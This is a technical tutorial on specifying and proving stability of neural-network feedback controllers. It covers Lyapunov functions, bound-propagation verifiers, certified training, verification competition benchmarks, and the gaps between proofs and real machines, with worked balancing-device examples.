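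**Walking.** A walking robot repeats a cycle of movements. After a push, it may return to the same gait and walk well but stay half a step behind its original schedule. *Orbital stability* is therefore defined by the robot's distance from the cycle as a whole. Engineers record the state once per cycle, for example whenever a certain foot lands, and study the *return map* P, which turns the state at one landing into the state at the next. The gait is a fixed point, x* = P(x*). According to *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration* (2026), the gait is orbitally stable if and only if all eigenvalues of the linear approximation of P at x* have magnitude below one. The eigenvalues are the factors by which small deviations in certain directions grow or shrink per cycle. If the largest magnitude is 0.8, a small deviation halves in about three cycles.

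This test covers only small deviations, so a requirement for a walking robot also needs to specify a region of starting states. *HALO* (Werner, Esteban and colleagues, 2026) looks for such regions using networks that compress the robot's state at each impact into a few numbers. It learns the return map in this compressed form and analyses it with Lyapunov functions. In simulations of a hopping robot and a humanoid, both controlled by reinforcement-learned policies, the compressed models predicted the boundaries of the regions of attraction. However, the proof that stability carries over to the full robot covers only states on the surface that the compressed model represents. The paper assumes that the robot approaches this surface fast enough from other states.

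A robot with several gaits has a region of attraction for each. *Gait Switching and Enhanced Stabilization of Walking Robots with Deep Learning-based Reachability* (2024) presents a method, tested on a simulated two-link walker, that switches gaits when a disturbance pushes the robot out of its current gait's region. The stability requirement for such a robot can allow it to recover into any of its gaits.

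**Tracking.** Beik-Mohammadi, Hauberg and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Contractive Dynamical Systems*, consider asymptotic stability sufficient when a robot arm only has to end up in the right place, but not when it has to follow a path, as in flexible manufacturing or work alongside people. For such tasks they use *contraction*, which requires any two trajectories to approach each other. If the state moves with velocity f(x) and J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of f, the condition is that, for some τ > 0 and at every state x,

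½(J(x) + J(x)ᵀ) ≺ −τI

Here ≺ means that all eigenvalues of the left side are below −τ. The distance between two trajectories then shrinks at least as fast as e^(−τt). With τ = 2 per second, a gap of 10 centimetres falls below 1.4 centimetres within a second. A tracking requirement should therefore specify τ.

The balancing device shows how contraction differs from asymptotic stability. Without disturbances, leans of 3 and 4 degrees both eventually return to zero, but after one step they are 2.6 and 3.8 degrees. The gap has grown from 1 degree to 1.2, so the loop does not contract there in the ordinary measure of distance.

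**Traffic.** For queues at traffic signals, stability usually means *strong stability*, in which the expected number of waiting vehicles, averaged over a long time, stays finite. *Max-pressure control* achieves this for any demand that the road network can serve with some capacity to spare. In its classical form, each junction gives a green light to the streams whose queues most exceed those on the roads ahead.

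*Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (Zhu and Tan, 2026) lists the assumptions for its version of this result, which include decisions at fixed intervals and a maximum red time. It also counts vehicles waiting to enter the road network. This matters because roads hold a limited number of vehicles, so the count inside can stay finite while the queue outside grows forever. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (2026) points out that a neural network that chooses the signals directly does not have the guarantee, even if its training uses the same measure of pressure. A finite queue can be ten thousand cars long, so the requirement needs to specify a maximum average queue as well as a range of demand.

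**Random plants.** When chance affects the plant, even a good controller may fail in some runs. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Su, De Sterck and Liu, 2025) uses the *p-region of attraction*, the set of starting states from which the system converges to the equilibrium with probability at least p, and proves a bound for checking it. If a Lyapunov function V falls on average throughout the region where V < c, except at the equilibrium, then a system that starts at x₀ in that region stays there and converges with probability at least 1 − V(x₀)/c. If V(x₀) is a tenth of c, the probability is at least 90%.

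Their method assumes that the randomness vanishes at the equilibrium, but gusts of wind continue there, so a plant exposed to them never settles completely. Schoellig and colleagues define a weaker property for this case, *mean-square boundedness*, which requires the expected squared deviation to stay below some limit in the long run. The balancing device lacks even this weaker property if its disturbances follow a bell curve, which puts no upper limit on their size. Sooner or later, a large enough push or series of pushes takes the lean past 5 degrees, and the device may never recover. For a loop like this, the requirement has to limit the probability of failure over a stated time, for example to one in a million per hour of use.

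## Proving stability with Lyapunov functions and neural network verifiers

Proving that the closed loop meets the written requirement usually takes a Lyapunov function V, an energy-like function that decreases along every trajectory. An engineer or a training program produces a candidate V, and a verifier then tries to prove that it decreases from every state in a region.

### The conditions on V

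Write g(x) = f(x, π(x)) for the undisturbed closed loop, so that xₖ₊₁ = g(xₖ). On a set S of states, V has to satisfy three conditions:

V(xₑ) = 0

V(x) > 0 for every other x in S

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) for every x in S

The constant κ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of V that the loop must remove at each step.

The conditions are of little use if the state can leave S. Suppose V = x² + y² and a verifier has checked the third condition on the square where x and y lie between −1 and 1. The state might move from the corner (1, 1), where V = 2, to (1.2, 0), where V = 1.44. V has fallen, but the state is now outside the square, where the verifier has not checked the condition.

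A *level set* solves this problem. It contains all states where V is below some number ρ, like the part of a bowl below a given height. Let B be the box that the verifier checks, and let S be the part of B where V(x) < ρ. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, prove that S lies in the region of attraction if every x in B satisfies

V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) and g(x) ∈ B

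The proof starts from any state x in S. V(x) is below ρ, so the second alternative must hold. The next state therefore lies in B, and its V is at most (1 − κ)·V(x), which is also below ρ. So the next state is in S too, and the same argument applies to it. After k steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ᵏ times its initial value, so V shrinks to zero as k grows. Since V is continuous and only the equilibrium has V = 0, the state must approach the equilibrium.

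The balancing device from the previous section follows xₖ₊₁ = 1.2xₖ + uₖ, where the command uₖ is −0.9xₖ clipped to between −1 and 1. With V = x² and the box from −6 to 6, V rises at leans of more than 5 degrees, so V does not fall throughout the box. The combined condition still holds with κ = 0.1 and ρ = 15, because leans of at least √15, or about 3.87 degrees, satisfy the first alternative and smaller leans satisfy the second. The proof therefore covers all leans below 3.87 degrees. The device recovers from any lean below 5 degrees, but the proven region is smaller because the proof requires V to fall by at least a tenth per step, which happens only up to 3.98 degrees.

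Earlier methods required V to fall throughout the box and then took the largest level set that fitted inside it. Yang and colleagues illustrate how much this can leave out with a two-dimensional system whose state shrinks by a tenth at every step. On a square box, the older approach with V = x² + y² certifies only the largest circle inside the square, or 79% of its area, whereas the new condition certifies the whole square. To find the largest ρ for a given V, their program starts from an estimate, finds one value that verifies and one that does not, and repeatedly halves the gap between them.

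### One graph for plant, controller and V

A suitable formula for V removes part of the work. One choice in Yang and colleagues is the quadratic function

V(x) = (x − xₑ)ᵀ(εI + RᵀR)(x − xₑ)

where I is the identity matrix, ε is a small positive number and R is a matrix that training adjusts. Whatever R becomes, V is zero at the equilibrium and at least ε times the squared distance elsewhere. The verifier then only has to check the decrease. For plants that need a more flexible V, the paper adds the absolute value of a network's output, |φ(x) − φ(xₑ)|, to a weighted sum of distances. It treats the controller in a similar way, subtracting the network's output at the equilibrium and adding the command needed there, so that the loop has its equilibrium in the right place before training begins.

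Engineers next combine the plant, the controller and V into a single *computation graph*, a list of elementary operations in which each uses the results of earlier ones. For the device, the graph multiplies x by −0.9, clips the result, adds 1.2x, squares the sum and subtracts x². The output is V(g(x)) − V(x), which the verifier has to show is negative. According to Li and colleagues, alpha-beta-CROWN accepts graphs with ordinary arithmetic, sines, exponentials, matrix products and the common building blocks of neural networks. Engineers can therefore enter most plant models without first approximating them with polynomials or straight lines.

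### Bounding the decrease over a box

Instead of evaluating the graph state by state, a verifier calculates a guaranteed upper bound on its output for a whole box.

*Interval arithmetic* does this by tracking the lowest and highest possible values after each operation. On the box from 2 to 3 degrees, the unclipped command lies between −2.7 and −1.8, so the clipped command is always −1. The next lean is between 1.4 and 2.6, and its square is between 1.96 and 6.76. The square of the present lean is between 4 and 9. The change in V is therefore at most 6.76 − 4 = 2.76. This bound is positive, so the check is inconclusive.

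In fact, V falls by at least 2.04 everywhere in this box. The interval bound is poor because it combines the largest next lean, which occurs at x = 3, with the smallest present lean, which occurs at x = 2. Cutting the box into smaller pieces reduces this mismatch. The two halves give upper bounds of exactly 0 and 0.51 on the change in V, which still don't prove that V falls. The four quarters give −1.11, −1.06, −0.96 and −0.80, which prove that V falls throughout the box.

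A bound that keeps the dependence on x succeeds without any cuts. Write y = 1.2x − 1 for the next lean. On the range from 1.4 to 2.6, the curve y² lies below the straight line through its endpoints, so y² ≤ 4y − 3.64 = 4.8x − 7.64. The curve x² lies above each of its tangents, for example the one at 2.5, so x² ≥ 5x − 6.25. Subtracting gives

V(g(x)) − V(x) ≤ −0.2x − 1.39

On the box this is at most −1.79, close to the true maximum of −2.04.

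*Linear bound propagation* applies the same idea to whole networks. Many networks consist of *ReLU* neurons, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). If a neuron's input keeps one sign throughout the box, the neuron is a straight line there and needs no approximation. If the input ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the verifier uses

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

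for some α between 0 and 1. It starts at the output of the graph and works back towards the inputs, replacing each curved operation with a line above or below it, whichever keeps the final bound valid. The result is one linear function of the state that bounds the whole expression. Li and colleagues report that this takes about as long as computing a gradient, the basic step of training. The "alpha" in the verifier's name refers to a technique that adjusts the slopes α until the bound is as tight as possible.

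Splitting a box reduces the error where a ReLU bends, as the device's clipping shows. The clipped command is ReLU(u + 1) − ReLU(u − 1) − 1, where u is the unclipped command. On the box from 1 to 1.25 degrees, u + 1 ranges from −0.125 to 0.1, so the first neuron switches between off and on. The straight line that the verifier uses as an upper bound on this neuron's output is up to 0.056 too high. If the verifier halves the box, the neuron is off throughout the upper half and needs no approximation there, and the maximum error in the lower half is 0.011.

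### Splitting boxes and searching for counterexamples

*Branch and bound* is the procedure of bounding each box, discarding those that verify and splitting the others. Different boxes can satisfy different parts of the condition. With ρ = 15, a box from 5 to 6 degrees verifies because V is at least 25 there, and a box from 2 to 3 degrees verifies because V falls.

The verifier also has to choose which side of a box to cut. The simplest rule is to halve the longest. Li and colleagues usually cut the side with the largest product of length and slope in the linear bound, because that variable is likely to contribute most to the uncertainty. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once, but the number of state variables still limits the method. Cutting every side into quarters produces 4 boxes for one variable, 4,096 for six and 65,536 for eight. Large regions of a real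 problem may need much finer cuts.

Before trying to prove the condition, the verifier searches for a state that violates it. In *projected gradient descent*, it picks many states in the box, moves each in the direction that makes the violation worse and returns any that leave the box to the inside. For the device, this search might find x = 5.5, where the next lean is 5.6 and V rises from 30.25 to 31.36. If the search finds nothing, the verifier calculates one bound for the whole box and then starts splitting the box. It continues the search inside the smaller boxes and returns "unknown" if it runs out of time.

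A counterexample of this kind disproves the claim about V, but does not necessarily show that the loop is unstable. For the marble in the bowl, a verifier would reject the squared distance from the bottom as V because it does not fall steadily, even though the marble comes to rest. Engineers can simulate the loop from the counterexample to see whether the controller fails there or they need a different V.

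### The equilibrium needs separate treatment

Splitting never succeeds on a box that touches the equilibrium. On the box from 0 to h, for small h, interval arithmetic puts the next lean between −0.9h and 1.2h, so its square can be as large as 1.44h². The square of the present lean can be zero, so the upper bound on the change in V is 1.44h², which shrinks with every split but never becomes negative. The straight-line bounds used above also fail here, because the change in V is exactly zero at the equilibrium and even a small error in the bound prevents a proof.

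One remedy is to allow a small tolerance. An example in Li and colleagues requires V to fall by a tenth at each step but allows an error of up to one millionth. The loop then satisfies V(g(x)) ≤ 0.9·V(x) + 10⁻⁶, so V eventually settles at or below 10⁻⁵. For V = x², this bound means a lean of at most about 0.003 degrees, which is practically upright, but it does not prove that the lean converges to exactly zero.

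Another remedy is to exclude a small level set around the equilibrium from the verifier's check. The verifier shows that every trajectory enters this set, and a separate argument covers what happens inside. For the device, this argument is short because the next lean is exactly 0.3x near the upright position. For a neural network, engineers can analyze the linear approximation at the equilibrium and bound its error.

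Yang and colleagues modified their verifier to split boxes at the equilibrium, which helps when V contains absolute values. With V = |x|, the change in V on the box from 0 to 1 is 0.3x − x = −0.7x, which a linear bound can match exactly, including at zero. If the box from −1 to 1 is not split, the absolute values bend at zero inside it, and the linear bound is too loose.

### Disturbances and other versions of the condition

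A disturbance can raise V even in a stable loop, so V no longer has to fall at every step. Li and colleagues give a condition that allows for this:

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) + ψ(w)

Here ψ(w) is an allowance for the disturbance w. If ψ(w) never exceeds ν, ν/κ is at most ρ, and each step ends inside the box, a loop that starts in the level set stays there.

For leans of up to 2 degrees, the device satisfies this with κ = 0.25 and ψ(w) = 3w². Disturbances of up to 0.5 degrees make the allowance at most 0.75, and 0.75/0.25 = 3 is less than 4, the value of V at 2 degrees. The lean therefore never exceeds 2 degrees, as item 2 of the written requirement specifies. But the inequality shows only that V settles at or below 3, a lean of 1.73 degrees, and item 1 requires 0.75 degrees. The loop meets item 1, since its actual worst case is 0.71 degrees, but this proof, though correct, is too weak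 to show it.

*Reachability analysis* is better suited to a deadline such as the one in item 1. The verifier bounds all states that the loop can reach in one step, uses that bound as the starting region for the next, and repeats. In the worst case the device needs eight of the ten allowed steps, so the proof still succeeds if the bounds are only slightly too wide.

If the plant model describes continuous motion instead of discrete steps, the proof depends on how fast V changes along the motion, so the verifier must bound the derivatives of V as well. The verifier must also show that trajectories cannot leave through the sides of the box. Contraction, the property that suits path tracking, requires checking pairs of nearby states, which doubles the number of variables.

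### Other proof methods

Bound propagation is one of several ways to check the condition. Another is *sum-of-squares programming*, which searches for a way to write the quantity that must be positive as a sum of squared polynomials. Such a sum cannot be negative. The search uses *semidefinite programming*, a form of optimisation over matrices. The method can handle ReLU neurons because y = max(z, 0) is equivalent to the polynomial constraints y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0.

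*Satisfiability solvers* search for values that make a formula true. To prove stability, engineers give the solver the negation of the Lyapunov condition, and the proof succeeds if the solver shows that no state satisfies it. The solver dReal accepts formulas with sines and exponentials and checks them to within a small numerical tolerance. Scripts written for dReal can run in alpha-beta-CROWN after changing the line that loads the solver.

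A *mixed-integer* method assigns each ReLU neuron a variable that is 0 if the neuron is off and 1 if it is on. Once these variables are fixed, the network is linear. The solver can rule out whole groups of combinations of values without trying each one.

*Exact enumeration* goes through all regions of the state space in which the network is linear. The device has only three, with boundaries at leans of about 1.11 degrees in either direction. In the middle region, V falls by 0.91x². Above it,

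V(x) − V(g(x)) = 0.44·(x − 5/11)·(5 − x)

which is positive up to exactly 5 degrees. The same holds for negative leans, so enumeration recovers the whole region of attraction without any approximation. A larger network can have far too many regions to list.

| Method | What it can handle | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Sum-of-squares and semidefinite programming | Polynomial plants and Lyapunov functions, and networks that polynomial or quadratic constraints can describe | Other functions need an approximation; the optimisation grows quickly with the number of variables and the degree |
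| Satisfiability solvers such as dReal | General formulas, including sines and exponentials | Formulas that combine a large controller, a complicated plant and a neural V |
| Mixed-integer encodings | ReLU networks, without approximation | The plant model must consist of linear pieces; time grows with the number of undecided neurons |
| Exact enumeration | Small ReLU networks with simple plants | The number of linear regions |
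| Bound propagation with branch and bound | General computation graphs, with many boxes checked in parallel | The number of state variables and the size of the region |

For small plants, the choice of verifier makes little difference to the run time. Yang and colleagues compared their verifier, which uses bound propagation, with DITL, a mixed-integer method from 2023, on controllers that DITL had produced. For a pendulum with two state variables, DITL took 7.8 seconds and bound propagation took 11.3, most of which was start-up time. The times were 448 and 129 seconds for a pole balanced on a cart, with four variables, and 1,935 and 217 seconds for a simplified aircraft with six. The aircraft times compare only speed, because DITL's program had missed parts of the box and Yang and colleagues used the same incomplete box for a fair comparison. When they corrected the program, DITL failed on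 the aircraft.

The competition for neural network verifiers compares tools more broadly, though most of its problems do not concern control. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, observe that the best tools are converging on bound propagation and branch-and-bound, run on graphics processors.

### Training a controller that a verifier can check

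A controller trained only for high reward may have no Lyapunov function that a verifier can confirm. Researchers therefore often train the controller and V together and include the decrease condition in the training objective.

In *counterexample-guided training*, a program looks for states that violate the condition, adds them to the training data and adjusts both networks until it finds no more. Earlier versions used a satisfiability or mixed-integer solver to find counterexamples, which made every round slow. Yang and colleagues find them with projected gradient descent during training and run the verifier only on the finished networks.

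Their objective adds several terms to the violations. One penalises chosen states that remain outside the level set, to make the set larger. Another keeps the weights small, which limits how sharply the networks' outputs can change between neighbouring states and makes the networks easier to verify. Training starts with a small box of states and enlarges it step by step. It enforces the Lyapunov function's decrease only inside the level set. This was essential for a drone with six state variables, because when the decrease was enforced throughout the box, the search always found further counterexamples, so no candidate was ready for verification.

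A verifier can fail even when there are no counterexamples. On the device's box from 2 to 3 degrees, V falls everywhere, so a search finds no counterexample for training to correct. But interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2.76, which is positive and so doesn't prove that V falls. Li and colleagues say that training on counterexamples usually needs specially designed starting weights and may produce networks that are hard to verify.

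*Certified training* uses the verifier's bound as the training objective. Linear bounds change smoothly enough with the weights for the training program to calculate which way to adjust them. In the example, where the bound is 2.76, the program would change the controller or V to reduce it. The program divides the region into boxes, penalises each box whose bound does not yet prove the condition, and splits those that do not improve. Counterexamples can still add a term to the objective. Li and colleagues report that a controller for a drone in two dimensions was five times faster to verify with certified training than with training on counterexamples.

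Both approaches optimise the controller for provable stability. If a team also needs low energy use or smooth movement, it must add these goals to the objective and may have to accept a smaller certified region. A team that already has a trained controller can keep the controller's weights fixed and train only V. If no V passes verification, the team can allow small changes to the controller.

### What researchers have certified

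In 2021, a group that included three members of Yang's later team presented a mixed-integer method that trained a controller and a neural Lyapunov function together. The group applied it to a pendulum and to four-rotor drones in two and three dimensions, and its controllers outperformed a standard linear controller. The method required a plant model made of linear pieces, so it could not check the original equations of motion directly.

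The 2024 method by Yang and colleagues removed this restriction. It also covered *output feedback*, in which the controller receives only some measurements, not the full state, and a second network, the *observer*, estimates the rest. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024), which studies both settings, explains that output feedback is harder to verify because the verifier has to cover every combination of a true state and an estimation error, and because the loop contains one more network. The table shows how long Yang and colleagues' verifier took on the controllers they trained.

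| Plant | What the controller sees | Variables to verify | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | Full state | 2 | 33 seconds |
| Vehicle following a path | Full state | 2 | 39 seconds |
| Drone moving in a vertical plane | Full state | 6 | 1.1 hours |
| Inverted pendulum | Angle only | 4 | 94 seconds |
| Drone holding its height | Six distance readings from a laser sensor | 8 | 8.9 hours |

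For the pendulum and the vehicle with full state information, the certified regions contained those of all the earlier methods in the comparison. The pendulum with angle measurements had a torque limit of a third of the torque that gravity exerts on a horizontal pendulum, so the motor cannot hold it still at more than about 19 degrees from upright. Earlier studies allowed more than eight times the gravity torque, which makes the problem far easier. The proofs for output feedback allow for an uncertain starting state but not for sensor noise.

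Yang and colleagues describe eight variables as a moderate number and say the remaining obstacle is the system's dimension. A humanoid with 30 joints has 60 joint angles and speeds, not counting the position and motion of its body. Splitting a space of that size into boxes is impossible unless the bounds are tight over very large boxes.

The number of neurons is a less useful measure of difficulty, because a small controller can be harder to verify than a large image network. The verification competition includes an image network with 138 million parameters, but the task is to show that small changes to a given picture do not alter the result. A Lyapunov condition must hold across a whole region of states, including states close to the equilibrium, where V barely changes.

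Later work has mainly made such proofs faster. Kaulen and colleagues report the alpha-beta-CROWN developers' claim that a technique added in 2025 more than halved the run time for verifying neural Lyapunov functions. The technique discards parts of a box that the existing bounds have already settled, which leaves less to split.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Lyapunov benchmark used in the competition, LSNC-ReLU. It contains a controller and a Lyapunov function for a drone in two dimensions. A small ReLU network replaces the drone's equations of motion so that tools without support for sines and cosines can take part. In each problem, the verifier must check the stability condition in a randomly chosen ring c₁ < V(x) < c₂. The ring excludes the equilibrium, where the condition is difficult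 to verify. The alpha-beta-CROWN team proposed the benchmark and used certified training to produce its networks, which may favour tools that calculate bounds similar to those used in the training.

Another control benchmark in the competition, cersyve, came from a different group. It tests whether a controller keeps the state inside a safe set (forward invariance), not whether the state converges, for plants with two to six state variables. Of its 12 problems in 2026, six had a valid proof and six had a counterexample. Alpha-beta-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Vibecheck solved all 12, and PyRAT and CORA solved 11 each. Three other tools found all six counterexamples but completed no proofs, which have to cover every state in the region rather than find a single bad one.

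## Checking what a proof covers and keeping it valid

A stability proof guarantees that the closed loop returns to its equilibrium if the plant behaves as modeled, the measurements are accurate and on time, the motor carries out the network's commands and the verifier's result is correct. A reviewer has to check each condition against the real machine and ask for evidence wherever it might not hold.

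The balancing device from the earlier sections is simple enough that we can work out by hand what would make it fail. Its lean, in degrees, follows xₖ₊₁ = 1.2xₖ + uₖ + wₖ, where the command uₖ is −0.9xₖ clipped to between −1 and 1 and the floor adds a disturbance wₖ of up to 0.5 degrees. Under these disturbances, the device must recover from a lean of 2 degrees to within 0.75 degrees of upright in ten steps (item 1 of the written requirement) and never lean more than 2 degrees (item 2). On a level floor, it must at least halve any lean of up to 1 degree at every step (item 3).

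### Errors in the plant model

Suppose a heavier load raises the growth factor from 1.2 to 1.3. Where the command is clipped, the next lean on a level floor is 1.3x − 1, which is smaller than x only if 0.3x < 1, so the region of attraction shrinks from 5 degrees to about 3.3. A quick test would not reveal the change, because small leans still shrink to 0.4 of their value at each step. But on the uneven floor, a lean of 2 degrees can become 1.3·2 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.1 degrees and keep growing. Even a factor of 1.22 breaks item 1, because the device can then need 11 steps to recover instead of the permitted ten.

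Engineers can look for such errors by comparing each measured lean with the one that the model predicts:

rₖ = xₖ₊₁ − 1.2xₖ − uₖ

This *residual* contains the effects of everything the model leaves out, including the floor, the load and a weak motor. The proof covers a recorded run only if the residual stays within 0.5 degrees throughout. If the true factor is 1.3, a lean of 2 degrees on a level floor produces a residual of 0.2 degrees, but a lean of 0.2 degrees produces a residual of only 0.02 degrees. The reviewer should therefore ask for recordings from the whole region that the proof covers, with both the lightest and the heaviest load.

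A team can also prove stability for a range of plants. For leans of up to 3 degrees, the clipped command removes between a third and nine tenths of the lean. If the growth factor is between 1.2 and 1.3, the next lean on a level floor is between 0.3x and 0.97x, so V = x² falls at every step, even if the factor changes from step to step within that range.

*Integral quadratic constraints* extend this idea to delays and to motion that the model omits. Engineers replace the uncertain part of the equations with an inequality that its input and output must satisfy. *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach* (Zenati and Aouf, 2026) uses such constraints to compare an uncertain plant under a trained network with a trusted reference loop. The method bounds the total squared difference between the two outputs and the largest difference at any moment,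 both in proportion to the disturbances and other signals involved. It leaves the trained network unchanged, which suits a reviewer who cannot ask for a new one. The paper applies the method to a one-joint robot arm and to a lander descending through a simulated Martian atmosphere. The bounds only limit how far the plant can stray from the reference loop, so someone still has to show that the reference loop itself behaves well.

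For some plants, engineers have no complete equations and must fit a model to recordings. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* writes the motion as an unknown matrix multiplied by a list of known functions, and calculates the matrix from the data. When the recordings contain errors, many matrices fit them, so the paper derives conditions under which one V is valid for all of them. For example, if the balancing device's lean grows from 1 degree to a measured 1.25 degrees without any command, and the measurement error is at most 0.05 degrees, the growth factor could be anywhere from 1.2 to 1.3. The list of functions is still an assumption. Extra functions do no harm, but if the list has no term for friction, none of the fitted models will include friction.

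### Delay and sampling

The requirement assumes that the device measures its lean every 20 milliseconds and acts immediately. If the command arrives one step late, small leans follow

xₖ₊₁ = 1.2xₖ − 0.9xₖ₋₁

Solutions of this equation oscillate, and their amplitude is multiplied by √0.9, or about 0.95, at each step. The loop is still stable, but a lean takes about 13 steps to halve, so the device fails item 3. The region of attraction also shrinks. After a shove to 4.2 degrees, the lean grows to 5.04 degrees before the first correction arrives, and the motor can no longer stop the fall.

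With two steps (40 milliseconds) of delay, the equation becomes xₖ₊₁ = 1.2xₖ − 0.9xₖ₋₂ and the loop is unstable. Small oscillations grow by about 14% per step, doubling in a little over five steps. In a simulation that starts at 1 degree, clipping eventually stops the growth, but the device keeps rocking about 2.4 degrees each way indefinitely.

The original Lyapunov function, V = x², cannot prove the loop stable with even one step of delay. Suppose the device leaned 1 degree at the last step and is now upright. The late command tips it to −0.9 degrees, so V rises from 0 to 0.81. A valid proof must include in the state any commands that have not yet reached the motor, which gives the verifier more variables to cover. The reviewer needs the longest measured time from sensor to motor, recorded while the processor is at its busiest, because an average hides the late commands.

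### Sensors, estimates and cameras

A sensor error of 0.1 degrees changes the unclipped command by 0.09 degrees. Under the worst constant push from the floor, the device can come to rest at a lean of (0.5 + 0.09)/0.7 = 0.84 degrees, above the permitted 0.75. The sensor error has to stay below 0.03 degrees to keep the resting lean within the limit.

When an observer estimates part of the state, sensor noise also distorts the estimates, and the output-feedback proofs by Yang and colleagues do not cover this. Filtering the measurements reduces the noise but adds delay, which can introduce another error.

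Cameras are harder to include in a proof because each image contains thousands of numbers that depend on light, dirt and background as well as on the plant's state, and no exact formula connects the numbers to these conditions. Direct verification of image networks currently covers only tiny camera movements. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark called MetaRoom, in which a verifier has to show that a network assigns the same label to an indoor object when the camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. A camera mounted on the balancing device would turn 8,000 times as far if the device leaned 2 degrees.

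A more practical approach is to treat the camera and its image network as one sensor, measure its errors, and prove that the control loop is stable for errors up to a bound. Because the bound comes from tests, it is supported only for the conditions tested. Low sun, for example, may cause a larger error than any in the recordings, and the error may persist in the same direction for many steps. A proof that assumes small random errors would not cover such an error. The reviewer should ask which lighting, weather and backgrounds the tests included, and whether another sensor can detect a wrong estimate.

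### Motor limits and computer arithmetic

A correctly clipped command can still exceed what the motor delivers if the motor is worn or the battery is weak. At a lean of 2 degrees, the device needs 0.4 degrees of correction per step to cancel the growth of the lean and 0.5 to cancel the disturbance from the floor. If a weak battery reduces the motor's limit from 1 degree per step to 0.9, the device can no longer reduce that lean in the worst case. The proof should use the limit measured at the lowest battery charge and highest motor temperature that users may encounter.

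A less obvious difference between the proof and the machine is in the arithmetic. Verifiers usually analyse a network as if it calculated with exact real numbers, but processors round after each operation. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which equals 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. The order of operations can also change a result, and a graphics processor may vary that order between runs.

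In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs for which rounding errors contradict a verifier's result. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can bound the exact output correctly and still fail to bound what the deployed network computes. They built networks designed to behave differently depending on the precision or order of the operations, and every verifier they tested missed this. Such sabotage matters most to a reviewer who receives a network from an outside supplier. Without sabotage, rounding errors in a small controller are normally tiny, and a proof can include them as a disturbance if V falls by a clear margin.

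Reduced precision needs more care. Suppose the device's motor accepts commands only in steps of 0.1. At a lean of 0.05 degrees, the network's command of −0.045 is rounded to zero, and the lean grows to 0.06. The device never settles exactly upright, but once it is within about 0.07 degrees of upright on a level floor, it stays within that range. It no longer meets item 3, but it would still be good enough for most purposes. A team can avoid some of these problems with fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number with the same number of decimal places. Szász and colleagues describe it as a promising route to proofs about deployed networks because its rounding errors have a known bound.

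Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to judge. The verification competition used to accept counterexamples that violated the specification only within a small tolerance. According to Ladner and colleagues, one tool could therefore correctly prove a property while another received credit for disproving it. Since 2026, the organisers have recomputed each counterexample with the same software version. A counterexample that holds only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ still earns points, but no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof.

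### Wrong results from verifiers

Verifiers are programs and have bugs. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou returned "verified" for every problem in a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image network. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that these results were unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou used. The competition's usual comparison of results could not expose the error because no participating tool had found a counterexample in that benchmark.

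Zhou and colleagues therefore built problems with known answers by training 26 small classifiers and planting 206 counterexamples that standard searches miss. Three established verifiers, alpha-beta-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou, wrongly returned "verified" for some problems with planted counterexamples. On one network with nine such problems, alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT each "verified" all nine in one of their two modes. Both relied on the same software library, which miscalculated certain layers that average neighbouring values. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share code. The library's developers have since fixed the bug.

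Errors of this kind have affected control as well, for example the incomplete check that let the mixed-integer method DITL pass the simplified aircraft.

To discourage false claims, the competition deducts 150 points for a wrong result and awards ten for a correct one. Its 2026 report lists 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT and one for alpha-beta-CROWN in the regular track. These counts also include missing counterexamples, so they do not show how many proofs were false. The organisers hope eventually to require verifiers to output a proof that a separate program can check. Some tools already do this, but Zhou and colleagues note that each method works only with a particular verifier.

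A reviewer can use their idea of a planted error to test the verifier. For the balancing device, the team could change the growth factor to 1.3 and run the verifier on the old certified region of 3.87 degrees. The verifier has to reject this region, because a lean of 3.5 degrees now grows to 3.55. If it returns "verified", nobody should trust its result for the real device.

### Certificates learned from recordings

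If a plant has a simulator but no equations that a verifier can use, a team may offer a Lyapunov function learned from recorded runs. In *Learning Stability Certificates from Data*, Boffi, Tu and colleagues (2020) record n runs from randomly chosen starting states and look for a Lyapunov function V that falls by a small margin along all of them. If V has k adjustable parameters, the chance that it fails somewhere along a new run is at most roughly proportional to k/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound holds only with high probability, because the recorded runs could be unrepresentative by chance.

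In one experiment, they learned a V for a simulated four-legged robot that recovers from random pushes under a hand-tuned controller. With 50,000 recorded runs, they had 99% confidence that V would fail on at most about 1.1% of new runs. Failure here means that V did not decrease as required at some step, not that the robot fell over.

Such a result is weaker than a proof over a region because it concerns a typical run instead of every run. Suppose a team releases the balancing device from leans spread evenly between −5.05 and 5.05 degrees. The device falls from the roughly 1% of leans that exceed its 5-degree limit, and there is a 37% chance that 100 recordings include none of these. A correct bound of 1% on the failure rate would still allow all these falls. The bound also wouldn't cover a user who always pushes the device to its limit, because the team chose its starting states differently.

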